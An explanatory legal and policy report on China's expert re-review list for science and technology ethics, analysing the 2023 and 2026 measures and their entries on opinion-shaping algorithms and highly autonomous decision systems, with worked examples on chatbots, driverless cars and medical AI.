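# China's expert re-review list for science and technology ethics and its entries on algorithms and autonomous systems

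## What the list is and how expert re-review works

China's expert re-review list names the kinds of research and development that need two ethics reviews before they may go ahead. The ethics committee of the organisation doing the work reviews it first, and then a panel of outside experts convened by a provincial or central authority reviews it again. The list is the annex to the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or 2023 Review Measures, which took effect on 1 December 2023. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other Chinese bodies issued them. In spring 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued rules for AI alone, the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or 2026 AI Measures, with a shorter list attached. The Chinese term for the second review, 专家复核, is also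 translated as "expert reconsideration" or "re-examination".

The 2023 annex has seven entries. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives them in full. In plainer words they are:

1. synthesising new species with a major effect on human health, values or the environment;
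2. putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing these into individuals in an animal's womb;
3. basic research that alters the nuclear genetic material, or the inheritance, of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation;
4. clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces as a treatment for neurological and psychiatric disease;
5. developing human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
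6. developing algorithmic models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and society and to guide social consciousness (the public-opinion entry);
7. developing highly autonomous automated decision systems for scenarios with safety or personal health risks (the autonomous-decision entry).

Most research in China falls outside this list. Under Article 2, ordinary ethics review covers work with human participants, their samples or their personal data, work with laboratory animals, and other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The list covers a few emerging activities whose risks may be large enough to justify an outside check, and Article 25 lets MOST revise it as needed.

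### Drafting history

The list grew out of a wider push by the Party and government to regulate research ethics. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics. The state news agency 新华社 published the text in *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022). The document identifies incomplete rules and weak mechanisms as problems and calls for ethical requirements throughout research and development.

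MOST put a draft of the Review Measures out for comment from 4 April to 3 May 2023. China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023) shows that the draft already contained the same seven entries. 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, found no substantive change in the scope of the rules between the draft and the final text. Article 31 of the draft, which AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) reproduces in English, set up a checklist of "high-risk" activities, while the final text refers only to activities that need expert re-review. Another edit gave sector ministries more freedom. The draft let their own ethics rules take precedence if these were no less strict than the Measures, while the final Article 54 requires only that they conform to the "spirit" of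 the Measures.

The final text is dated 7 September 2023, and MOST published it on 8 October. According to MOST's official notice, 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, had agreed to it. The signatories include the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission but not the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, although one of the entries concerns public opinion. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, published in a Chinese medical ethics journal, 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) credited the Measures with pioneering expert re-review for larger ethical risks.

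### From application to decision

Under Article 5, the organisation's own ethics committee decides whether a project is on the list. Organisations working in life sciences, medicine or AI must have such a committee if their research touches "ethically sensitive areas". The drafters left that phrase vague, which 顾 and colleagues regret. The committee needs at least seven members, including people with technical, ethical and legal expertise and some from outside the organisation.

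No authority confirms the committee's classification in advance. If a company's committee concludes that a new recommender model cannot mobilise public opinion, the project goes through ordinary review and the province receives no application. Anyone may complain to the authorities under Article 46, but an outsider would have to know about the project first. Classification is probably the weakest point in the procedure, because the company sets up and funds the committee that decides whether the company needs outside review, although Article 4 requires the company to protect the committee's independence.

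Once the committee has classed a project as listed, it does the initial review. At least five members must attend, two-thirds of those present must agree, and they generally have 30 days from accepting the application. Under Article 15, they must consider the fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability of work on algorithms, along with data security and emergency plans. Only if the project passes does the organisation apply to the authority, which is either the department that the provincial government has put in charge of ethics review or the State Council ministry for the industry. The organisation submits the original application, the committee's initial opinion and any other material the authority asks for.

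The authority assembles a panel of at least five people, drawn from technical peers of high standing and from experts in fields such as ethics and law. (In the Chinese text, five is the minimum for the whole panel, though CSET's English translation could be read as requiring five technical peers plus the other experts.) Nobody from the committee that did the initial review may take part. The panel either approves or disapproves, and Article 30 requires two-thirds of all its members for either opinion, or four votes on a panel of five. A three-to-two split yields no opinion, and the drafters made no provision for that case. The authority generally replies within 30 days of receiving the application.

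The decision then goes back to the committee, which under Article 32 bases it on the panel's opinion. Article 32 alone leaves a little room for the committee to approve a project that the panel turned down. But under Article 47, an organisation is in breach if it carries out a listed activity without passing both reviews, so in practice the panel can veto a project.

### What the panel judges

Under Article 29, the panel judges whether the committee's initial opinion is compliant and reasonable. Compliant means in line with Chinese law and ethical requirements. Reasonable means that the committee assessed the potential risks and the precautions fully and appropriately. The assessment should also take account of the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science, so a panel may weigh how much the country wants a technology as well as how risky it is.

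The text does not require a test of the model itself. Panel members may call in the committee and the developers for an explanation and look into anything else they think necessary, so they could ask for test results. But no rule specifies which abilities to test, who should run the tests or what result would be unacceptable. The 2026 AI Measures add only that an application must describe the project's testing and evaluation methods. The lack of a required test matters less for a stem-cell study, because an expert can learn most of what will happen from the protocol. An AI model's abilities may become clear only after training, in which case a file written beforehand gives experts little to judge.

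### After approval

The organisation must register a listed activity within 30 days of approval on a national platform that MOST is responsible for building, and include the implementation plan and the outcome of both reviews. By 31 March each year, it reports there on the committee's work and the progress of its listed activities. A new committee must also register within 30 days. The platform's user manual, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (中国科学技术信息研究所, 2023), was available by November 2023 and has separate sections for registering committees and listed activities.

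The committee must also re-examine the project, generally at least every six months, compared with up to twelve months for an ordinary project. It can suspend or end the work. If the ethical risk changes significantly, Article 33 requires the project to go through both reviews again.

### What the 2026 AI Measures changed

Ten bodies signed these rules on 20 March 2026 and released them on 2 April as MIIT's joint notice No. 75 of 2026, according to the English translation of the official notice in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026). Other published accounts give different dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) gives 20 March as the date of adoption, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) gives 2 April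 as the date of issue. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives the date of issue as 3 April, which is when MIIT announced the rules, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

Article 37 puts the rules in force on the day of issue. 中科院物理所's *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics that reprints the full Chinese text, gives that day as 20 March. The rules therefore formally applied for thirteen days before the public could read them. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, also from Han Kun, count from 2 April, which is a sensible date for a company to use but differs from the one in the notice.

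The 2023 Review Measures remain in force alongside the 2026 AI Measures. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the official explanation from MIIT's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司), describes the 2023 rules as the general framework and the 2026 rules as a version adapted to AI. Article 23 of the AI Measures refers to the 2023 rules for the panel's make-up, voting and standards.

The changes are mostly in who does what. MOST alone published the 2023 list, while MIIT and MOST maintain the AI list with other departments. MOST retains overall guidance of research ethics, and MIIT leads on AI. The signatories now include CAC but not the military committee. Where applicants apply now depends on their ownership. Central state-owned enterprises, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the responsible ministry. All others apply to a provincial department,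 including private AI developers, however large their models.

The rules also allow ministries or provinces to set up service centres, outside bodies that review projects for clients, paying or otherwise, that lack a capable committee of their own. An authority may also assign a centre to run a re-review. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), allowed both roles without separating them, so a centre could have checked its own work. Article 11 of the final rules forbids a centre to do both for the same activity. MIIT has since begun a pilot of the new arrangements, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

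Several smaller changes affect the initial review and the timetable. Article 15 groups the committee's questions under six headings: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Applicants who object to a decision have three working days to appeal, and an appeal with sufficient grounds leads to a new decision within seven. The authority's 30-day limit for a re-review no longer includes the word "generally". The 2023 rules already aimed to fit both reviews into 72 hours in a public emergency. For listed AI projects, the initial review should now generally take no more than 36 of those hours, which leaves the panel about a day and a half. Article 26 lists the filing and registration regimes for algorithms and generative AI among those that can replace re-review if they already include ethics as a condition.

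### The three AI entries, 2023 to 2026

The AI list keeps entries 5, 6 and 7 of the 2023 annex and drops the other four. The Chinese text of the three entries, as given in an explanation by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's Department of Science and Technology (工业和信息化部科技司), matches the annex character for character. The English versions differ, so a reader comparing only those might suspect a change of policy.

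| Entry | Key Chinese terms, identical in 2023 and 2026 | CSET's English of the 2023 annex | CSET's English of the August 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-machine | 人机融合系统; 生命健康 | "health" | "life and health" |
| Public-opinion | 舆论社会动员能力; 社会意识引导能力 | "channel social awareness" | "channel social consciousness" |
| Autonomous-decision | 高度自主能力; 自动化决策系统 | "high degree of autonomy" | the same |

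Where the two English columns differ, the draft's version is closer to the 2023 Chinese, so the differences don't show that the drafters changed anything. Geopolitechs' translation of the final annex is more misleading. Its phrase "influence public opinion" suggests a lower threshold than the ability to mobilise it, but the threshold in the Chinese text has not changed. Both lists end with a promise of dynamic adjustment, yet the wording of the AI entries has stayed the same since the April 2023 draft, even though the technology has changed a great deal in those three years.

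The human-machine entry is the hardest of the three to interpret. Neither set of rules defines "fusion" or how strong an effect on behaviour or emotion must be. Entry 4 already covers clinical studies of invasive implants, so the obvious remaining candidates are other devices that couple a person's body or brain to a machine. SESEC's summary omits the word "fusion" and describes systems that significantly influence behaviour, psychological states or health, which would include a companion chatbot. 段 and colleagues likewise treat ethics review as the base layer beneath China's new rules on human-like AI. That is a fair description of ethics review in general, but it does not make a chatbot on a phone a fusion system. On the wording alone, the narrower reading is better.

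### A worked example

Suppose a private AI company in one province wants to develop a system that its ethics committee decides is on the re-review list, and no other filing regime exempts the system from expert re-review. The company applies to the committee on 1 June 2026 (day 0), and the committee accepts the file that day. All periods are in calendar days.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 June 2026 | The committee accepts the application |
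| 30 | 1 July 2026 | Ordinary deadline for the initial review; the company applies to the province the same day |
| 60 | 31 July 2026 | Deadline for the panel's opinion; the committee approves at once and work may start |
| 90 | 30 August 2026 | Deadline for registration on the national platform |
| – | 31 January 2027 | First follow-up review due, six months after approval |
| – | 31 March 2027 | Annual reports due |

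The project would ordinarily start by day 60 at the latest. The start would be later if the committee extends its own deadline for a complex case, asks for revisions, or waits to meet after the panel has reported, since no separate deadline covers that meeting. If the province is late, no rule treats the delay as approval. There is also no minimum period. If the committee and the panel both met on 1 June, they could lawfully clear the project that day, though even a couple of weeks would be quick. Under the emergency procedure, the target would be 4 June.

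If the company had started on 1 June without waiting, it would have breached Article 47 of the 2023 Review Measures. Under Article 49, the company investigates itself first. If the company or its managers are the suspects and no higher body oversees them, the provincial science and technology department takes over. Neither the 2023 Review Measures nor the 2026 AI Measures set their own penalties. The 2026 AI Measures refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, while the August 2025 draft named only the scientific progress law. Under Article 112 of that law, as 顾 and colleagues summarise it, authorities can order a correction, stop work that received public money or produced illegal gains, and recover the money or confiscate the gains. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation, impose administrative penalties and temporarily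 bar the offender from publicly funded research.

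## Algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness

The public-opinion entry covers the development of algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and society and guide social consciousness (具有舆论社会动员能力和社会意识引导能力的算法模型、应用程序及系统的研发). Social consciousness is roughly the ideas and attitudes that people in a society share. Neither the 2023 Review Measures nor the 2026 AI Measures define these terms, so the ethics committees have to interpret them.

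### What the words cover

The four biomedical entries in the 2023 annex cover "research" (研究), while the three technology entries cover 研发 (research and development), which includes product development. *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), a set of ethical norms for AI from an expert committee linked to MOST, counts scientific research, technical development and product development as 研发. It treats supply (production, operation and sales) and use as separate activities. The norms are not part of the Measures, but they are the nearest thing to an official definition. On that definition, the entry covers building a new ranking model for a news app but not running the app. *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a guide from Chongqing's science and technology bureau, extends ethics review in the city to the supply and use of AI, but the national entry still covers only 研发.

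The entry applies based on what an algorithm is able to do, regardless of the developer's intent, and sets no minimum number of users. This is awkward to apply because the ability to mobilise people depends partly on having an audience. A ranking model that influences nobody on a test server might influence millions of people in a popular app. The committee decides before the work starts, so it has to judge from the plan. Under Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures, the plan must describe the algorithm's mechanism, the data sources, the intended products, and the expected fields of use and user groups.

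A change between the draft and final texts pushes committees to focus on the developer's stated purpose. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, would have required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final Chinese text mentions only the risks of the expected application. It therefore does not expressly require a company planning a customer-service model to consider whether someone could use it to run thousands of fake accounts.

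In *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, the law firm Zhong Lun suggests deciding which activities belong on the list by considering factors such as how controllable the technology is, how severe and widespread the harm could be, and who the intended audience is. A committee could use these factors in a borderline case, though they do not appear in the Measures.

The entry covers models as well as applications and systems, so a developer can fall under it without building a finished product. This is one of the clearest differences from China's internet rules, which mostly regulate services.

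The word for "guide", 引导, has a history in Party language. *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径* (万, 2024) quotes Xi Jinping's call to steer algorithms with mainstream values and increase the capacity to guide public opinion. So the Party considers that capacity desirable when the Party itself holds it. The entry probably reflects a worry that companies and researchers will acquire it without supervision, more than a general objection to influencing what people think.

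### "And" or "or"

The Chinese text joins the two abilities with 和, "and". CSET's translations of the 2023 annex and the 2025 draft use "or", as does Zhong Lun, while Geopolitechs keeps "and". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a Chinese summary by the law firm Han Kun, omits mobilisation and describes the entry as covering algorithmic models able to guide social consciousness.

If a system needs both abilities, the entry covers something like a news app's recommender, which shapes what people believe and can also spread a call to boycott a company. If either ability is enough, two further groups come in:

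- systems that mobilise people without changing their views, such as a tool that works out which members of a chat group to alert, and when, so that the most people turn up at an event;
- systems that change views without gathering anyone, such as an AI tutor that gradually shapes how pupils see their country's history.

The wording suggests that an algorithm must have both abilities. The drafters used 或, "or", elsewhere in the annex when they meant alternatives, as in "animal embryos or fetuses". The older internet test, from which they seem to have taken the idea of mobilisation, also uses "or", which they did not copy. But Chinese drafters often use 和 just to link items in a list. In the human-machine entry it joins behaviour, emotions and health, and it would be strange if a system had to affect all three to be covered. CAC has also varied the conjunction in its own rules, as the next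 part shows.

"Both" is the better reading, but only slightly. MOST has the power to interpret the 2023 text, and MIIT shares that power over the 2026 text with other departments. Until they interpret the texts, a committee can choose the reading that suits its company.

### Where the mobilisation test comes from

CAC was already using the idea in 2017. Its rules on online comments, *互联网跟帖评论服务管理规定*, took effect on 1 October 2017 and applied to platforms with "news and public opinion attributes and social mobilisation functions", with 和 ("and") joining the attributes and the functions. Later that month CAC published *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*, which based the level of security assessment for new technology in online news partly on the technology's public opinion attributes and capacity for social mobilisation. ByteDance's news and media apps, whose algorithms decided what users saw, also faced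 a Party backlash that year. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), the Party saw this use of algorithms as a threat to its ability to set the agenda of public discussion.

The test took its present form in rules that CAC released on 15 November 2018 and put into force on 30 November, as USITO's *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services* records. The wording now used "or", so a service qualified if it had either public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability. *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, by 王 and 杨 of the law firm Guantao, quotes the rules' definition, which covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move them to take part in a particular activity.

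China Media Project describes the rules' targets as services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. The rules made companies assess their own security when launching or expanding such services. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) points out that they did not add restrictions on what people could post.

王 and 杨 advise companies to read the test broadly, since almost any information service for the public may meet it. CAC reused the test in three sets of rules, which took effect in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, January 2023 for deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered text, sound and images) and August 2023 for generative AI. Under each set, providers whose services meet the test must file and undergo a security assessment.

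The public-opinion entry does not refer to these rules, but it uses the same phrase, 社会动员能力, and evidently borrows it from them. It adds the ability to guide social consciousness. If a listed system needs both abilities, the entry is narrower than the filing test, which requires only one attribute.

### How filing differs from re-review

| | Expert re-review under this entry | Algorithm filing and security assessment |
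|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing a model, application or system with the listed abilities | Providing a service with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability |
| Stage | Before the work starts | Around the public launch |
| Authority | A provincial department or central ministry, through an expert panel | CAC and its provincial offices |
| What they examine | The ethics committee's assessment of risks and precautions | The algorithm, the company's security assessment and, for generative AI, the model itself |
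| Result | Approval or disapproval | A filing number and a public record |

Filing rules differ a good deal between types of system. A provider can file a recommendation algorithm after launching it. Article 24 of the recommendation rules, quoted in the Guangzhou city government guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, gives the provider ten working days from the start of the service. The provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. According to Sheehan, developers must also disclose how they trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and CAC publishes a limited version of the filing.

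Regulators review generative AI much more closely. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company gives the provincial internet office a security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without the extra layer of content moderation, so officials can see how the model behaves without that layer. The provincial office tests the model and passes the file to CAC for another review. If the model fails, the company must change the documents or adjust the model's abilities and apply again. A company that only calls an already filed model through an interface needs only to complete registration, which does not require a security assessment report.

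The assessment draws on basic security requirements for generative AI that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. These cover training data, the model and safeguards. 贾 (2024), in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, notes that the requirements are not binding but give officials an important reference. CAC therefore examines a working chatbot more thoroughly than an ethics panel has to, but it does so late in development and mainly for security and content.

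### Does filing make re-review unnecessary?

Article 34 of the 2023 Review Measures exempts a listed activity from expert re-review if the state already controls it through "administrative approval and other regulatory measures" that include ethics. When the rules were new, 顾 and colleagues expected the exemption to help with clinical trials and human genetic resources, and did not mention algorithms. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures is much more specific, naming filing and registration for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

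This may mean that the public-opinion entry leads to very few re-reviews. Most systems that can mobilise the public are offered as online services, so their providers already have to file. If filing already makes ethics a condition, nearly all of these systems don't need re-review.

The point about filing is largely right, especially on the broad reading that 王 and 杨 recommend. If a listed system must have both abilities, the point is true almost by definition, because any such system offered as an online service can mobilise people and so meets CAC's test. It is much less certain that filing makes ethics a condition.

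The filing rules give some support for this. Article 7 of the recommendation rules requires providers to have management systems and technical measures for ethics review, and Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules imposes a similar duty, as Zhong Lun explains. The recommendation rules also cover algorithms that generate content, according to 解 and colleagues, so the duty should apply to chatbots too. Zhong Lun reports that a working ethics committee has become a "vital assessment criterion" for companies registering algorithms. MIIT's official explanation presents Article 26 as an effective way to reduce companies' compliance burden, which would make little sense if no filing regime qualified.

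But Article 24 does not require any information on ethics, and the titles of the four documents that the Guangzhou guide lists for an algorithm filing do not mention it either. One of those documents, which describes how the company carries out its algorithm security duties, might include details of an ethics committee. Those details would not show that a particular algorithm meets ethical requirements. Geopolitechs states that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file, but its own translation of the 2026 AI Measures contains no such duty. Zhong Lun's remark about committees is the closest support for the claim, though it does not amount to a requirement to submit proof for each project.

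The exemption in Article 26 requires ethics to be 审批条件、监管内容 ("approval condition, regulatory content"), with only a Chinese list comma between the two terms, so it is unclear whether both are required. CSET's translation of the draft, which had the same exemption, adds "and", while Geopolitechs adds "or". If either is enough, a duty to maintain an ethics review system probably qualifies, because it makes ethics part of what CAC regulates. If both are required, ethics must also be a condition for approval, and an ordinary algorithm filing may not count as an approval. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, 刘 (2025) describes the legal nature of filing as disputed and argues for treating it as an administrative fact. The generative AI process looks much more like approval, because officials can turn a model down.

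The exemption also has a timing problem, because re-review is due before development, while companies file around launch. 解 and colleagues take the exemption to cover activities that have already completed a filing that includes ethics review. On their reading, a company starting work on a new system can't use the exemption yet, and it mainly helps with later versions of filed products. But the article itself refers to activities "subject to" filing measures, which could include a project whose developer will have to file later. The company could then skip the outside panel because of a filing perhaps a year away, and the public might already be using a news feed before the company filed it.

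Companies with public products will probably claim the exemption, and they have a reasonable argument for it. The exemption removes only the outside panel's review, and the company's own ethics committee must still review the project. Article 34 of the 2023 rules also requires regulators and developers to carry out their ethics duties strictly. Article 26 of the AI Measures has no such sentence, although the 2023 rules still apply to anything the AI Measures don't cover.

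The entry still applies to some systems despite the exemption, because filing covers only systems that become a public service in China. The generative AI rules exclude companies that only do research and development or use a model internally, as 解 and colleagues note. They also exclude models built solely for customers abroad. If such a model has the listed abilities, its developer has no generative AI filing to offer in place of re-review. Oddly, this makes outside ethics review easier to avoid for models with a large Chinese audience than for models with none.

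### Four cases

A news feed algorithm is the clearest example of a listed system because it selects what people read and can push a call to action to a large audience within hours. Developing a new one should need re-review unless the exemption applies. The company must file within ten working days of launch, and it has a fair argument for the exemption because the recommendation rules impose an ethics duty. If the authority accepts that argument at the development stage, the company can launch the feed without an outside ethics review.

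The choice between "and" and "or" matters more for a public chatbot. Its answers can clearly shape opinions, but it usually talks to one person at a time and may have no way to organise people. A committee that requires both abilities could reasonably leave a simple question-and-answer bot off the list, but leaving off a bot that can post on social media or message groups would be harder to justify. Either way, the company should expect to file, and officials will test the model before issuing a filing number. The chatbot is therefore the strongest candidate for the exemption, at least if ethics need only be part of what CAC regulates.

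An **open-weight base model** is a general model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The entry covers models, so it can apply even if the developer has no finished product. The model may be able to write persuasive messages in huge numbers once somebody connects it to social media accounts. But the developer can describe the expected use as coding or research, and the final 2026 rules no longer expressly require an assessment of misuse. If the developer also runs a public chatbot on the model, it has to file for that service. If it only publishes the weights, the duty to file will often fall on whoever builds a service with them, although the deep synthesis rules can also require technical suppliers to file. A company that only publishes weights therefore has a weaker claim to the exemption, but it has a good chance of persuading its own committee that the entry doesn't cover its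 model.

A model used only inside a laboratory is normally not filed, so it gets no exemption. Suppose a university trains a model to write political messages and measures how far they change volunteers' minds. Using volunteers is enough to bring the project under ordinary ethics review. Because the team is building a system to guide opinion, the project should also need re-review if the entry requires only one of the two abilities. If it requires both, the university could argue that a closed experiment mobilises nobody, and the committee would have to decide whether the entry refers to what the model can do in the laboratory or what it could do outside.

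## Highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk

The public-opinion entry depends on what an algorithm is able to do. The autonomous-decision entry also depends on where the developer means to use the system. In Chinese it reads 面向存在安全、人身健康风险等场景的具有高度自主能力的自动化决策系统的研发. A project is on the list only if it meets three conditions:

- the system makes automated decisions (自动化决策);
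- it has a high degree of autonomy (高度自主能力);
- the developer is building it for a scenario with risks to safety, personal health or the like (面向存在安全、人身健康风险等场景).

In CSET's translation, Article 52 of the 2023 Review Measures explains the terms "minimal risks" and "at least", but not "highly autonomous" or "automated decision-making". MIIT's official explanation of the 2026 AI Measures repeats the entry on these systems without comment.

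### What the three conditions mean

Automated decision-making in this entry is better understood in its ordinary sense, in which the system itself selects an action without a person making each choice. Article 73 of China's Personal Information Protection Law defines the term more narrowly, as using a computer program to analyse and assess a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and then making a decision. Legislators had lenders, advertisers and online shops in mind. That definition fits the entry badly, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian isn't assessing anyone's habits, and a power-grid controller may handle no personal data. A committee that used it would leave out most of the machines that can injure people, but would still cover software that decides who gets health insurance.

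Article 24 of that law lets people refuse certain decisions made *only* by automated means, which implies that automated decision-making can involve a human. If the entry uses the term in the same way, the question of human control falls under the second condition, autonomy.

A circuit breaker is automatic but not highly autonomous, because it follows one fixed rule. A highly autonomous system presumably works out how to reach a goal and handles situations its designers did not foresee. Autonomy can be measured by how much the system can choose and by how rarely a person checks it, and a system can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, an AI planner might devise a long and inventive plan while a person approves every step. The Measures don't indicate which matters more, so a company could try to take a project off the list by adding an employee who approves each decision. This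 approval might be a real safeguard, but it might do little if a tired operator has to give it several hundred times a day.

The scope of the third condition depends on the meaning of 安全. The word means both safety and security, and it appears in the Chinese terms for cybersecurity, data security and national security. English versions tend to translate it as "safety", and SESEC's summary uses "safety-critical", an engineering term for systems whose failure can kill or injure people. However, the entry mentions personal health separately, which suggests that 安全 covers more than injury. If it includes security, a system that breaks into computer networks on its own could be on the list even if nobody gets hurt.

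The character 等, "and the like", follows the two risks and may extend the entry to other scenarios, such as automated trading that could set off a financial crash, although Chinese drafters sometimes use 等 just to close a list. Since Article 25 reserves the re-review list for activities with potentially major ethical risks, a sensible committee would extend the entry only to scenarios with comparable stakes.

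### Official scales of autonomy

Official ethics guidance comes close to defining "highly" only for cars. In July 2025 MOST released an ethics guideline for research and development on driving automation, through the AI subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee. The guideline uses levels from 0 (emergency assistance) to 5 (full automation) and sets different requirements for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* (2025). The division of responsibility in the table below comes from Wang's *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (2025). The last two columns apply the entry's wording to each level.

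| Driving level | Who is responsible under the guideline | On the list, narrow reading | On the list, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The human driver | No | No |
| 3 | The driver, developer or manufacturer, depending on the situation | No | Yes |
| 4 | The same as Level 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Generally the driving system itself | Yes | Yes |

Neither Digital Policy Alert nor Wang mentions any link between these levels and expert re-review. A committee could use the scale to assess cars, but it would be little help with a surgical robot.

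Other scales serve other purposes. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry bulletin, reports that a national standard of May 2026, GB/Z 177, grades phones, glasses, speakers and other AI devices from L1 (responds) to L4 (collaborates). The standard measures how intelligent a product is, and L4 is not yet fully worked out. The Shanghai AI industry association has drafted a scale for AI agents, *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法* (2026), but an association's standard is not government guidance.

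As of early December 2026, China appears to have no official scale of autonomy for ethics review in general. Two bodies close to MIIT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, plan standards on ethics risk assessment and review procedures, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). One of these standards might eventually include such a scale.

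### Scenario triggers and capability triggers

A rule with a **scenario trigger** applies because of where people will use a system, while one with a **capability trigger** applies because of what the system can do, wherever they use it. Suppose a company trains a vision model to recognise objects. Under a scenario trigger, the model needs review if it steers a lorry but not if it sorts parcels. Under a capability trigger, it could need review even for sorting parcels if it were capable enough.

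Scenario triggers are easier to apply before work starts, because the developer can state the purpose in the project plan. They work poorly for general-purpose AI, which has no single purpose. Capability triggers can cover such systems, but someone has to choose a threshold and assess the model against it, possibly before the model has been built.

The autonomous-decision entry requires both a capability (high autonomy) and a scenario (a setting where safety or health is at risk). By contrast, scholars at Nanjing University published a draft AI law in April 2026 that, as Concordia AI summarises it, requires only one of the two. The draft treats AI as high-risk if people use it in fields such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, or if it has capabilities such as automated decision-making or social mobilisation that may cause systemic risk. An AI system with no particular field of use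 could therefore still count as high-risk.

When the 2023 rules came out, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in *AI Safety in China #4* that the entry "could include a broad category of AI systems", though it noted that the meaning of some categories was unclear. The entry does span many industries, since cars, hospitals, factories and power stations all have safety risks. But Concordia AI's paraphrase describes highly autonomous systems that themselves "pose risks to safety or personal health", whereas the Chinese text refers to scenarios that carry those risks. A general model that could help a criminal plan a cyberattack poses a risk, but its developer has not necessarily built it for a risky scenario. The entry therefore applies much more narrowly to general-purpose AI.

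### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi is the clearest case. The law firm Han Kun calls Level 4 高度自动驾驶, "highly automated driving", using the same word for "highly" as the entry, so Level 4 is a natural starting point for the narrow reading. On the broad reading, Level 3 also qualifies, because the car drives itself for part of the journey even though a person must be ready to take over.

Companies would have a weak case for calling a taxi less autonomous because it has remote staff, as long as the car makes the ordinary driving decisions and the staff step in only when something goes wrong. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require one remote safety officer per test vehicle by default, or one for up to three vehicles with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models.

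Manufacturers may be able to qualify for the exemption through vehicle approval. In November 2023 four ministries began a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that were ready for mass production. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model needs product approval before it can join the road pilot, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The first mandatory safety standard for these two levels, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would also require automated cars to pass a traffic-rules test when the manufacturer applies for production approval.

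Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures does not name vehicle approval, but its list of regimes ends with 等 ("and others"), and Article 34 of the 2023 rules covers administrative approvals in general, so vehicle approval could qualify. However, it must also make ethics a condition. Besides protecting life, the 2025 guideline deals with algorithmic discrimination, privacy and whether people can understand the system's decisions. A test on traffic rules would miss most of that, though a manufacturer could argue that a safety test covers ethics because protecting life is the main ethical issue in driving. Approval also comes when a car is ready for production, after most of the development. On the present evidence, a company developing a Level 4 system should expect re-review.

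### Medical AI

Medical AI always meets the health condition, so whether it is on the list depends on how much the doctor decides. In August 2026 the national ethics committee's medical subcommittee published a guideline on AI in medical imaging, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026). It limits AI to a supporting role and requires a doctor to settle the final diagnosis and treatment. On the narrow reading, a tool that marks possible tumours for a radiologist would therefore be off the list. On the broad reading, which is based on what happens in practice, the tool has in effect made the decision for patients if it clears thousands of scans as normal and no doctor opens them.

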